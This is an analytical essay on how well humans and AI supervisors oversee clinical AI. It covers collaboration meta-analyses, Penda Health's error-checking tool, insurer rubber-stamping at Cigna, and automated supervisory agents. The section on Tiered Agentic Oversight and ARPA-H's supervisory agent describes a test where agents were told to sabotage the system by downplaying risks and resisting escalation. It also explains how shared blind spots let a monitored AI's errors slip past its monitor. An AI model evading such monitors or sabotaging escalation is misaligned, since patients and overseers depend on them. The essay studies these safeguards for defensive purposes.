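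Doctors can also improve the AI's answers. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* reports a 2025 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which Lam and colleagues found that physicians' input made AI models better at diagnosing complex cases, though they tested only a small number. The physicians acted more like the AI's colleagues than like approvers of its work.

Doctors can still trust AI too much even when it helps overall. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI that gave doctors spoken suggestions while they interviewed the patient, and reports a signal of overreliance. An early suggestion might be especially hard to resist because it arrives before the doctor has formed an opinion of the case.

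The pooled trial results are still largely inconclusive. Wang and colleagues found that clinicians with a language model scored 4.9 percentage points higher than clinicians without one on combined measures of diagnosis and management (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 9.12), but this average came from only two studies. The prediction interval, which estimates the effect in a new setting, ranged from a loss of about 32 points to a gain of 41. In three studies that measured time, the AI made no overall difference to how long the work took.

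Wang and colleagues compared clinicians who had AI with clinicians who did not. Someone deciding whether to require a doctor's approval needs to know whether a doctor and AI together perform better than the AI alone. In the studies that allowed this comparison, they did not always do so.

### When combinations beat the better partner

The largest body of evidence on that comparison is the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). They searched more than 5,000 papers and found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. These experiments provided 370 comparisons, from medicine and many other fields.

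To combine such different studies, they used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. A *g* of 0.5 means that one group did better by half a standard deviation. They measured the combination against two baselines:

- Compared with people alone, the combination did better, with a *g* of 0.64.
- Compared with whichever of the two was better alone, it did worse, with a *g* of −0.23.

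The same experiments can show that people with AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Studies of AI as an aid usually report the first comparison, but the second matters more for oversight of an AI that is more accurate than the people overseeing it.

The average also combines opposite results. Human-AI combinations outperformed both people and the AI alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In the guardrailed AMIE trial, overseers similarly tended to improve the weaker human drafts and worsen the stronger AI drafts.

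Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that gave people the same kind of AI help on different tasks. The AI was 73% accurate both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews, but the people were much better with birds:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

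The AI got 27 of every 100 bird pictures wrong, but only 10 of the final answers were wrong. People must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors (63%), and more if they also changed any correct answers to wrong ones. On the hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected, so they did not meet the break-even condition.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. If it is right, it would be a problem for scalable oversight, because overseers would tend to become unable to recognize the AI's errors just as it surpassed them at the task.

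This finding may not hold in every setting. Results varied enormously between experiments, and the researchers could explain only part of the variation. In most of the tasks, a person made the final choice from a fixed list of options. When the task was to create something, such as a text or image, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

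A physician's review involves both decision and creation tasks. Reordering a list of diagnoses is mostly a decision, while writing a warning about when to go to the hospital is closer to creation. Overseers in the AMIE trial tended to make the AI's work worse when they reordered diagnoses and improve it when they wrote warnings. This fits the meta-analysis, although one small trial can't confirm it.

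*Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a 2025 analysis of 52 studies in clinical settings, found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians using AI rarely outperform both clinicians alone and AI alone. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones, and clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case themselves first.

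In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that AI alone will probably become the best care for many cognitive tasks. They claim that having humans correct AI errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance" (quoted in Medical Economics, *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026). They rely mainly on Vaccaro and colleagues and on the review of 52 studies.

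The two sources don't support the claim equally well. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when the AI was better than people, adding people made the results worse. As Medical Economics quotes it, the clinical review found that teams did not outperform AI alone. That would also be true if doctors had no effect on accuracy and their approval only wasted time.

Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, that some recent studies still find doctors equal to or better than AI, and that models can behave unpredictably when testers try to make them fail. Two of them also have a financial interest in AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a healthcare AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Ranji replied in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement give reason for caution.

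I think the essay makes a strong case against assuming that review helps, but a weaker case for removing review. An average over many experiments is limited evidence about an AI that is usually better than the doctor but occasionally makes a dangerous mistake the doctor would recognize.

The mammogram experiment suggests that senior doctors catch more of an AI's bad advice, but they may also reject more of its good advice. Emanuel and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust and override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate, and report that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. A clinic choosing its reviewers would need to measure how often the same people reject bad advice and how often they reject good advice, which few of these studies did.

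### How closely the experiments resemble a clinic

The most common objection to these experiments is that the participants were too junior. This is a fair criticism of the hallucination study and the study of novice students. It is less convincing for the AMIE trial, whose overseers were experienced doctors, and for the mammogram experiment. Very experienced radiologists in that experiment also followed bad suggestions, although experience seems to reduce the problem.

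Participants in a simulation can't harm a patient, so they may have tried less hard than they would at work. They also had more time than many doctors do. The Pakistani trial allowed 12.5 minutes per case, compared with perhaps 5 at Akido if its productivity claims are right. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that automation bias is a particular risk under time pressure or a heavy workload. It adds that clinicians may have to review AI output less carefully to get the savings the AI was meant to bring.

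Doctors in most of these studies could not question or examine a patient, which is a good reason to doubt that the results apply to K Health's doctors, who speak to every patient by video. This limitation matters much less for asynchronous oversight, where the reviewer also works from text, and a written case with an AI recommendation attached is quite similar to the clinician cockpit.

The planted error rates were high, at half of the cases in the flawed group of the Pakistani trial and 30% of the mammograms after the first ten, while doctors rated fewer than 4% of Mo's messages as poor. But diagnosis is harder than writing an acceptable message, and AMIE's first diagnosis was wrong in 44% of the real cases at Beth Israel. In many of those cases, AMIE listed the right diagnosis further down, so its list was less misleading than a planted error.

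A high AI error rate could bias the results in either direction. Frequent mistakes should make doctors suspicious, so they might catch an even smaller share in a clinic where mistakes are rare. But trusting the AI does less damage when it is usually right. If very experienced readers responded to correct and incorrect AI advice as they did in the mammogram experiment, they would average about 71% accuracy with an AI that was wrong 30% of the time and 80% with one that was wrong 5% of the time, and would miss more than half of the AI's errors in both cases.

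The age of the models is harder to allow for. The Pakistani trial and the hallucination study both used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be more difficult to spot. Studies with planted errors can't show whether they are, because researchers choose the errors and may choose ones that a current model would never make. A better test would mix a current model's own mistakes with its correct drafts at a realistic rate and give them to experienced doctors with a normal day's workload.

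## Interfaces and AI checkers that help clinicians find errors

Clinicians might catch more errors if the screen made them easier to see or if software did part of the checking. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tried software checking with the usual roles reversed. The clinician diagnoses the patient and chooses the treatment, and an AI called AI Consult looks for mistakes in what the clinician has written.

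Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which Vyonne Njeri saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. The AI tool displayed a yellow box on her screen with a prompt to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whooshing sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the AI's advice helpful about half the time, and says the rest is seldom wrong.

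### From a button to a traffic light

Njeri is a clinical officer. Clinical officers provide most primary care in Kenya, after three years of training and a one-year internship, and they see patients without a doctor in the room. Penda introduced its first version of AI Consult in February 2024. Officers had to click a button to get comments from OpenAI's GPT-4o on their notes so far.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations. The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%) and judged that the officer had at least partly followed it in 67 of those (58%). Officers acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. In 362 visits, they kept a potentially harmful plan even though the AI had offered helpful guidance.

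The officers' apparent preference for bad advice over good may simply reflect how often they left their plans unchanged. When the researchers reviewed the most serious cases, they found that most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment already in the officer's notes. An officer can follow an endorsement without changing the plan, whereas following good advice usually requires a change. Officers made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of visits, which alone could explain much of the difference between how often they followed bad and good advice.

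Penda's own earlier audit of 100 consultations found no unsafe advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, an audit of that size would find none only about once in 3,000 tries. The two groups of reviewers probably defined harm differently, or the tool changed between the two reviews.

The second version, from January 2025, checks every visit without waiting for a request. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Whenever the officer finishes an important field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, GPT-4o reviews everything entered so far and returns one of three signals, usually within about three seconds:

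- **Green:** no concerns. A check mark appears.
- **Yellow:** a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the officer can open the advice or ignore it.
- **Red:** a serious concern. A pop-up blocks the screen until the officer acknowledges it. The officer can then change the decision or leave it as it is.

Penda worked out many of the details through testing. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward about changing it. Early versions showed red too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold. Officers also needed the green check mark, because without it they sat waiting in case a warning was coming.

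### The comparison across 40,000 visits

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from January to April 2025. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the AI, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits using the written records.

In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the history and 10% fewer in choosing tests. These are relative reductions. The paper's other figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with AI Consult and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. So even with AI Consult, raters found a clinically meaningful treatment error in about half of visits.

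The raters saw only the notes, so the study may overstate how much the AI helped. AI Consult prompts officers for missing details, so those who had it wrote longer notes. A better note can reflect better care or just a fuller account of the same care. Fuller notes could most easily explain the large fall in history-taking errors, and are less likely to explain better choices of medicine. Two raters who judged the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

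The extra checking lengthened the median visit from 13.0 minutes without AI Consult to 16.4 minutes with it, and most of the difference came from visits with many alerts.

### Coaching clinicians to act on alerts

AI Consult did much less in its first month. Treatment errors were only 4% lower than in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be chance. Penda found the reason by tracking the share of visits "left in red", where the AI's final output on some part of the visit was still a red alert. For the clinicians without access, it ran AI Consult in shadow mode, which recorded the alerts without displaying them. At the start, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, so the clinicians who could see the alerts were hardly acting on them.

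Penda responded with coaching. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained how they used the tool, and managers praised clinicians who used it well. Each clinician also saw how their own left-in-red rate compared with their peers', which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

Coaching doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Penda also made the software faster and its alerts more reliable during the first month. The slow software and unreliable alerts may have contributed to the death of an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. During the visit before the infant died, AI Consult issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

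Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and hardly changed in the other group. Clinicians in the AI group may have become better at their work or just learned what to write to avoid a red response. The physicians' ratings suggest that at least some of the improvement was real.

Rewarding clinicians for clearing alerts risks encouraging them to give in to wrong ones, because the left-in-red rate improves whether or not the alert is right. A clinic could limit this risk by having experts review a sample of alerts and crediting clinicians for those they were right to reject.

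### The randomized trial that followed

A stricter test began a few days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and death.

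Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment can reverse the direction of the raw difference here because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the control group. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with AI.

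The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, an ambitious target for a tool that gives advice. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better even if their treatment is imperfect. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Some clinicians in the control group may also have benefited from AI Consult. Every Penda clinic had used the first version in 2024, and half of the clinicians in the 2025 study had just spent weeks using the second. Clinicians who had learned from its alerts could have kept those habits while in the control group, which would have made the AI look less useful than it was.

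A panel of six Kenyan family physicians rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officers' decisions were justified in only 28.4% of cases. Because officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, at least 521 of the 716 unjustified decisions were to follow it only partly or not at all.

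This trial offered no incentives to use the tool, so it is a fair test of what happens when a clinic installs a good checker and lets staff use it as they choose. The earlier study suggests that a clinic could get more from the same software by coaching its staff.

### What reversing the roles changes

At Penda the clinician decides first, so their initial judgment is recorded and can be compared with the AI's and with the final decision. When a doctor edits an AI's draft instead, nobody knows what the doctor would have decided without it. Shadow mode, in which the AI runs but clinicians don't see its alerts, adds a second comparison by showing which errors the AI would have flagged. For example, the hidden system produced several red alerts about a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, who later died.

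The reversal also changes what happens when a busy clinician doesn't read the AI's output. A doctor who signs an AI's draft without reading it passes on the AI's errors, while a clinical officer who dismisses an alert without reading it leaves their own errors uncorrected. As AI improves, signing drafts unread does less harm, but dismissing alerts unread means missing more good advice.

The AI can check only what the officer enters. In three of the 12 patient safety reports from the 2025 study, it could not have helped because the history or the notes were too limited. This is a form of the missing-question problem in which the human fails to ask the question.

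Penda's method can't save much of a clinician's time, because the clinician still has to do the whole job before the AI checks it. It improves the quality of human work, which is valuable where doctors are scarce, and the AI costs only 4 US cents per patient. A service that wants each doctor to handle more patients needs the AI to write the first draft, so it needs another way to make the doctor's check useful.

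### Deciding before or after the AI

An interface can require reviewers to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This should reduce automation bias, because the reviewer has already thought about the case independently. Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested both orders in a randomized trial with 70 clinicians. Some saw the AI's opinion first, and others gave their own first. In both versions, the AI then compared the two opinions and pointed out where they agreed and disagreed.

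Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant. The AI alone scored 90%.

So committing to an answer before seeing the AI's gave no clear advantage, which fits the review of 52 clinical studies described earlier. But independent thinking should help most when the AI is wrong, and with an AI that scores 90%, these average scores mostly reflect cases where it is right. A better test would plant errors in the AI's answers and compare the two orders only on those cases.

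Deciding first also uses up most of the time that an AI draft is supposed to save. A clinic could ask reviewers to decide first on a random sample of cases. This would keep them in practice and let the clinic measure how often they disagree with the AI when they haven't seen its answer.

### Explanations

Reviewers might find errors more easily if the AI's predictions came with explanations. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this by giving 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing problems. Some clinicians saw predictions from deliberately faulty models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were chest X-rays with highlights on the areas that had influenced the model.

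Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The faulty predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, so the explanations did not reliably help clinicians notice that the model was using the wrong evidence.

A language model can now explain its answer in ordinary medical prose, which a doctor can follow more easily than a colored patch on an X-ray. But the explanation may also make a wrong answer more convincing, as the trial with novice medical students suggests.

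Every alert at Penda comes with a reason and a suggested action, yet officers often did not follow sound advice. An explanation probably helps most when it gives the reviewer something to check, such as a blood test result or a line in a guideline, and least when it only makes the conclusion sound reasonable.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

Doctors could review far more patients if the AI passed them only the cases it might have got wrong. This requires a signal that separates good answers from bad ones, and AMIE's confidence estimates at Beth Israel did not provide one.

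AI Consult's colors did better. Korom and colleagues compared its final signal with the physicians' ratings of the same visits:

| Part of the visit | Error rate after red | After yellow | After green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colors were useful for everything except judging the choice of tests, where they didn't help at all. A senior doctor with limited time can reasonably start with the red cases. But the colors aren't reliable enough to decide which cases go unchecked, because the raters found a treatment error in a third of the green ones. Some of these may be differences of opinion, given how often the raters disagreed, but there are too many to dismiss.

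A clinic also needs to know how much harm an error would cause, as well as how confident the AI is. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of being wrong about which cold remedy suits a healthy adult, and a 2% chance of being wrong that a man's chest pain is harmless. A doctor should review the chest pain first, so a sensible system would route cases by expected harm, which combines the chance of an error with its severity.

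### Links to the transcript

The video study of AI co-clinician recommended linking each conclusion in a note to the evidence for it. A doctor could then click on "no abdominal pain" and see the patient's own words, or find that the patient never said so. This should make false statements much quicker to catch, and the reviewer would be checking them against evidence the AI didn't write, rather than against the AI's own explanation.

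The case for links rests mostly on argument so far, with little trial evidence. Links also work only for things the AI included. The draft message to Amy Zhang failed to warn her about ibuprofen, and a missing warning has no link for a reviewer to check. Links in the other direction might help. If the screen highlighted every patient statement that the plan had not used, her remark about taking ibuprofen for headaches would stand out. Neither kind of link would reveal a question that the AI never asked.

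A hospital that adds links from notes to transcripts should check whether doctors still read the rest of the transcript, because a reviewer who follows five links and finds all five correct may assume the whole note is sound.

### Tiered Agentic Oversight

The next step is to have a second AI do the review and pass to a person only the cases it flags. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system modeled on how a nurse might refer a case to a physician, and the physician to a specialist. The agents are language models instructed to play these roles.

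One agent reads the case and chooses other agents with the expertise it needs, and another assigns them to up to three tiers. Each chosen agent then reports a risk level from low to critical, its confidence in that assessment, its reasoning, and whether the case should go to a higher tier. A single vote to escalate triggers a referral, although the tier above can discuss the case and send it back. A final agent reads all the opinions and makes the decision.

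The system can also refer cases to a human clinician. Kim and colleagues found that it often did so even when its agents were highly confident, mainly because they rated the risk as high or critical. This comes closer than a simple confidence cutoff to routing cases by probable harm.

The system beat the best competing method on four of five sets of safety questions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it responded appropriately to 64.6% of prompts designed to provoke unsafe medical answers, compared with 60.6% for the runner-up, so more than a third of its answers were still inappropriate. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised its accuracy on triage questions from 40% to 60%. These questions ask which action fits a given ethical priority when resources are short, so the result is weak evidence of whether the system would notice a missed heart attack.

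Removing the agents in the lowest tier reduced safety the most. Putting the strongest models there worked almost as well as using them in every tier, and putting the weakest there was less safe. This makes sense because a case that the first tier wrongly clears never reaches the others. Hospitals often do the opposite, placing junior staff at the front and experts behind them, and an AI system that used a cheap model as its first filter would have the same weakness.

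Tiered Agentic Oversight is still a research system. The evidence for it comes from written benchmarks and does not show that it can supervise another AI that is treating patients.

### ADVOCATE's supervisory agent

In January 2026, ARPA-H, a US federal agency that funds ambitious health research, announced a program to fund two AI agents for cardiovascular care in *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)*. Between visits, the first agent will manage care for people who have heart failure or have had a heart attack, and it will be able to change some of their prescriptions on its own. The second, called the supervisory agent, will monitor the first.

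The supervisory agent will review what the patient reports and what the clinical agent proposes, then estimate how urgent the situation is, how accurate and certain the clinical agent's reasoning is, and how much harm acting or failing to act could cause. It will then let the output through or send it to a clinician. If the clinical agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisor can stop it and switch it to a safe mode.

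ARPA-H says it wants to "get past the current paradigm" in which clinicians approve each output. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who runs the program, expects the supervisor to be harder to build than the agent it supervises, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*.

ARPA-H has since chosen Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc to build competing clinical agents, and Stanford University to build the supervisor. Stanford's design has three stages, each using more computing power than the last. The first filters out unusual cases, the second applies fixed rules, and in the third an AI auditor researches the case and explains its verdict on each claim. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the agents in their health systems, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate them independently.

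There are no results yet. The two-year targets are for the clinical agent to make serious errors less than 3% of the time and for the supervisor to be more than 95% successful at judging the clinical agent's accuracy. The large randomized studies with patients come after that.

The 95% target needs a more precise definition. If 3% of outputs contain a serious error, a supervisor that approved every output would classify 97% of them correctly but catch no serious errors. ARPA-H would need separate targets for the share of serious errors the supervisor catches and the share of good outputs it lets through.

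Suppose the supervisor catches 95% of serious errors and correctly passes 95% of other outputs. If the clinical agent makes 300 serious errors in 10,000 outputs, the supervisor catches 285 and misses 15. It also stops 485 outputs that were fine. Clinicians would therefore review 770 cases instead of 10,000, and more than a third of those would contain a serious error. If this works, it would scale oversight much further than reviewing five cases in the time of three. Clinicians would also know that errors were common in the cases they saw, which should make them more alert.

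### Shared blind spots

That calculation assumes that the supervisor is as good at spotting the clinical agent's real mistakes as it is at spotting errors in general. But the two language models may have learned from much of the same text and may lack the same knowledge. If half of the 300 serious errors came from a gap that both models share, and the supervisor missed all of those, it would let through about 158 serious errors instead of 15, while still catching the other half at the same rate as before.

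ARPA-H requires developers to build and train the supervisor independently of the clinical agent, partly so that the supervisor does not simply agree with it. But both agents will start from existing general-purpose models and learn from the records of the same health systems. If those records rarely mention a drug's side effect, both agents may fail to learn to look for it.

Tiered Agentic Oversight is more exposed to shared gaps in knowledge because, in its main tests, the same model played every role, including the "nurse" and the "cardiologist". Different instructions can change how a model approaches a case, but they can't supply a fact it never learned. Kim and colleagues tested sabotage by telling some agents to play down risks and resist escalation. Safety fell as they added more of these agents, though less than in two rival systems. A shared gap in knowledge could be harder for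 the system to withstand than sabotage, because no agent would have the knowledge to catch the error.

A person and an AI are less likely to make the same mistakes than two AI models are, which may be part of the reason AI Consult helps clinical officers. Stanford's fixed rules could help in a similar way, though only with dangers that someone has thought of. For example, a rule against a dangerous drug combination works even if neither model knows the combination is dangerous.

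A health system could use shadow mode to measure the overlap before anyone relies on the supervisor. Kaiser plans to use this mode with ADVOCATE's agents. Clinicians would review every output as usual while the supervisor silently recorded which ones it would have approved. The health system could then study the outputs that the supervisor approved and clinicians rejected. This comparison would not reveal errors that both missed, so the health system would also need to track patient outcomes.

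## How approval becomes nominal

Software that passes only doubtful cases to a doctor is useful only if the doctor reviews them properly. Nominal review is approval that meets a formal requirement but has almost no chance of changing the outcome. One of the best-documented examples comes from the American health insurer Cigna, whose doctors signed payment denials that software had prepared.

That software handled insurance claims, not diagnoses, and Cigna says it didn't use AI. The case still matters because insurance law in many states required a doctor to review such denials, and Cigna met that requirement in form by having a doctor sign them.

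### Cigna's batch denials

In the fall of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. The denial letter was signed by a medical director, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the same director had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

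Cigna's PxDx system, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, checked claims against a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses that justified each one. If the diagnosis on a bill wasn't listed for that test or treatment, the software marked the claim for denial, and a medical director signed the denial in a batch with many others. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds. Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

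The costs explain why Cigna wanted it. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor looking at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests cost no more than that, so Cigna had paid for them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, which would not have covered a proper review, so the savings depended on the doctor doing almost nothing.

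Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx speeds up payment for about 50 common, low-cost tests and procedures, and that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care. In a longer statement, Cigna said that it pays 94% of these claims automatically and that the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. It added that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, that patients who use in-network providers should not receive a bill, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

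Both sets of figures could be right. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims that went through PxDx, the system handled about 5 million claims in those two months, and most led to a quick payment. The software may also have applied Cigna's policies correctly nearly every time. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed it, said it cheaply identified claims the company had a right to deny. But he said no doctor or nurse reviewed them, and a doctor can't find the exceptions without opening the file.

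Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Opening the file therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible decision. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the blood draw. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals would have exposed few of its mistakes.

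### The lawsuit and California's law

Policyholders sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Under the health plans, a medical director was to decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that its process complied because medical directors used the software. Drozd found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

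This ruling addressed only whether the plaintiffs had a plausible case, and no court has yet decided whether Cigna broke the law. Drozd dismissed the claim for wrongly denied benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also dismissed three of the six plaintiffs, whose insurance claims, according to Cigna, had not gone through PxDx.

In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. The plaintiffs call this superficial rubber-stamping. The dispute is partly about what a review has to include, since a doctor could check two codes against a policy very quickly without learning anything about the patient.

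One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed giving the plaintiffs until October 29 to ask to represent other policyholders as a class, and letting arguments on that question run until March 2027. Cigna had already produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. A similar class action against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

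California already allowed only a physician or another competent licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. It also requires the professional to decide by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. The governor signed the law in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2025, according to the law firm Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

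An insurer would struggle to avoid SB 1120 by saying that its system is not AI, because the law also covers algorithms and "other software tools". It applies to reviews after treatment too. But it sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require testing whether reviewers notice mistakes, so an insurer could still record that a doctor had considered a patient's history after only glancing at it. State insurance law also generally can't regulate plans in which the employer pays the claims itself.

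Other states word their rules differently. According to the American Medical Association, Arizona now requires the medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment. Nebraska says that AI may not be the sole basis for a denial. Arizona's rule looks harder to satisfy with a batch signature. Under Nebraska's, an insurer might argue that the signature is a second basis for the denial.

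A doctor reviewing a diagnostic AI has better reasons to be careful than Cigna's doctors did, because a mistake can kill someone. Cigna also designed its process to take very little of a doctor's time. But a clinic could end up with a similar process without intending to, even with an accurate AI and conscientious doctors.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Accurate AI gives the reviewer few mistakes to find, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a task loosely modeled on screening airport baggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and gave up searching sooner.

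Some of those misses may have been slips of the finger. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let volunteers correct their previous answer, and most of the effect disappeared. An undo button might likewise help a doctor who clicks "send" too quickly, but it wouldn't help one who never noticed the mistake.

The best medical evidence comes from breast cancer screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe mixed 50 mammograms with known cancers, and 50 without, into the normal workload of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists at the clinic missed 30% of these cancers, while radiologists who read the same images in a laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer, missed 12%. The laboratory readers also knew they were in an experiment and had no patients waiting, so the rarity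 of cancer in the clinic may not explain the whole gap.

An earlier study, *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (2003), seems to conflict with this. Gur and colleagues varied how often abnormalities appeared in chest images, from 2% to 28%, and found no significant effect on accuracy. But they measured how well readers could tell normal images from abnormal ones, and rarity may mostly change how suspicious an image has to look before a reader calls it abnormal. A radiologist who has seen 200 normal mammograms in a row can be just as able to tell a cancer from normal tissue, yet need stronger signs of cancer before reporting one.

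Reading a SOAP note differs from searching an image, so the effect may not carry over. The planted-error trials described earlier can't settle this because errors in them were common. Still, it would be surprising if doctors were immune. A reviewer who has approved 200 good drafts has sound statistical reasons to expect the next one to be good, and this expectation makes it easier to explain away a detail that doesn't fit.

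### Skill may fade

Reviewers may also get worse at a task if they stop doing it themselves. The most cited evidence is from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

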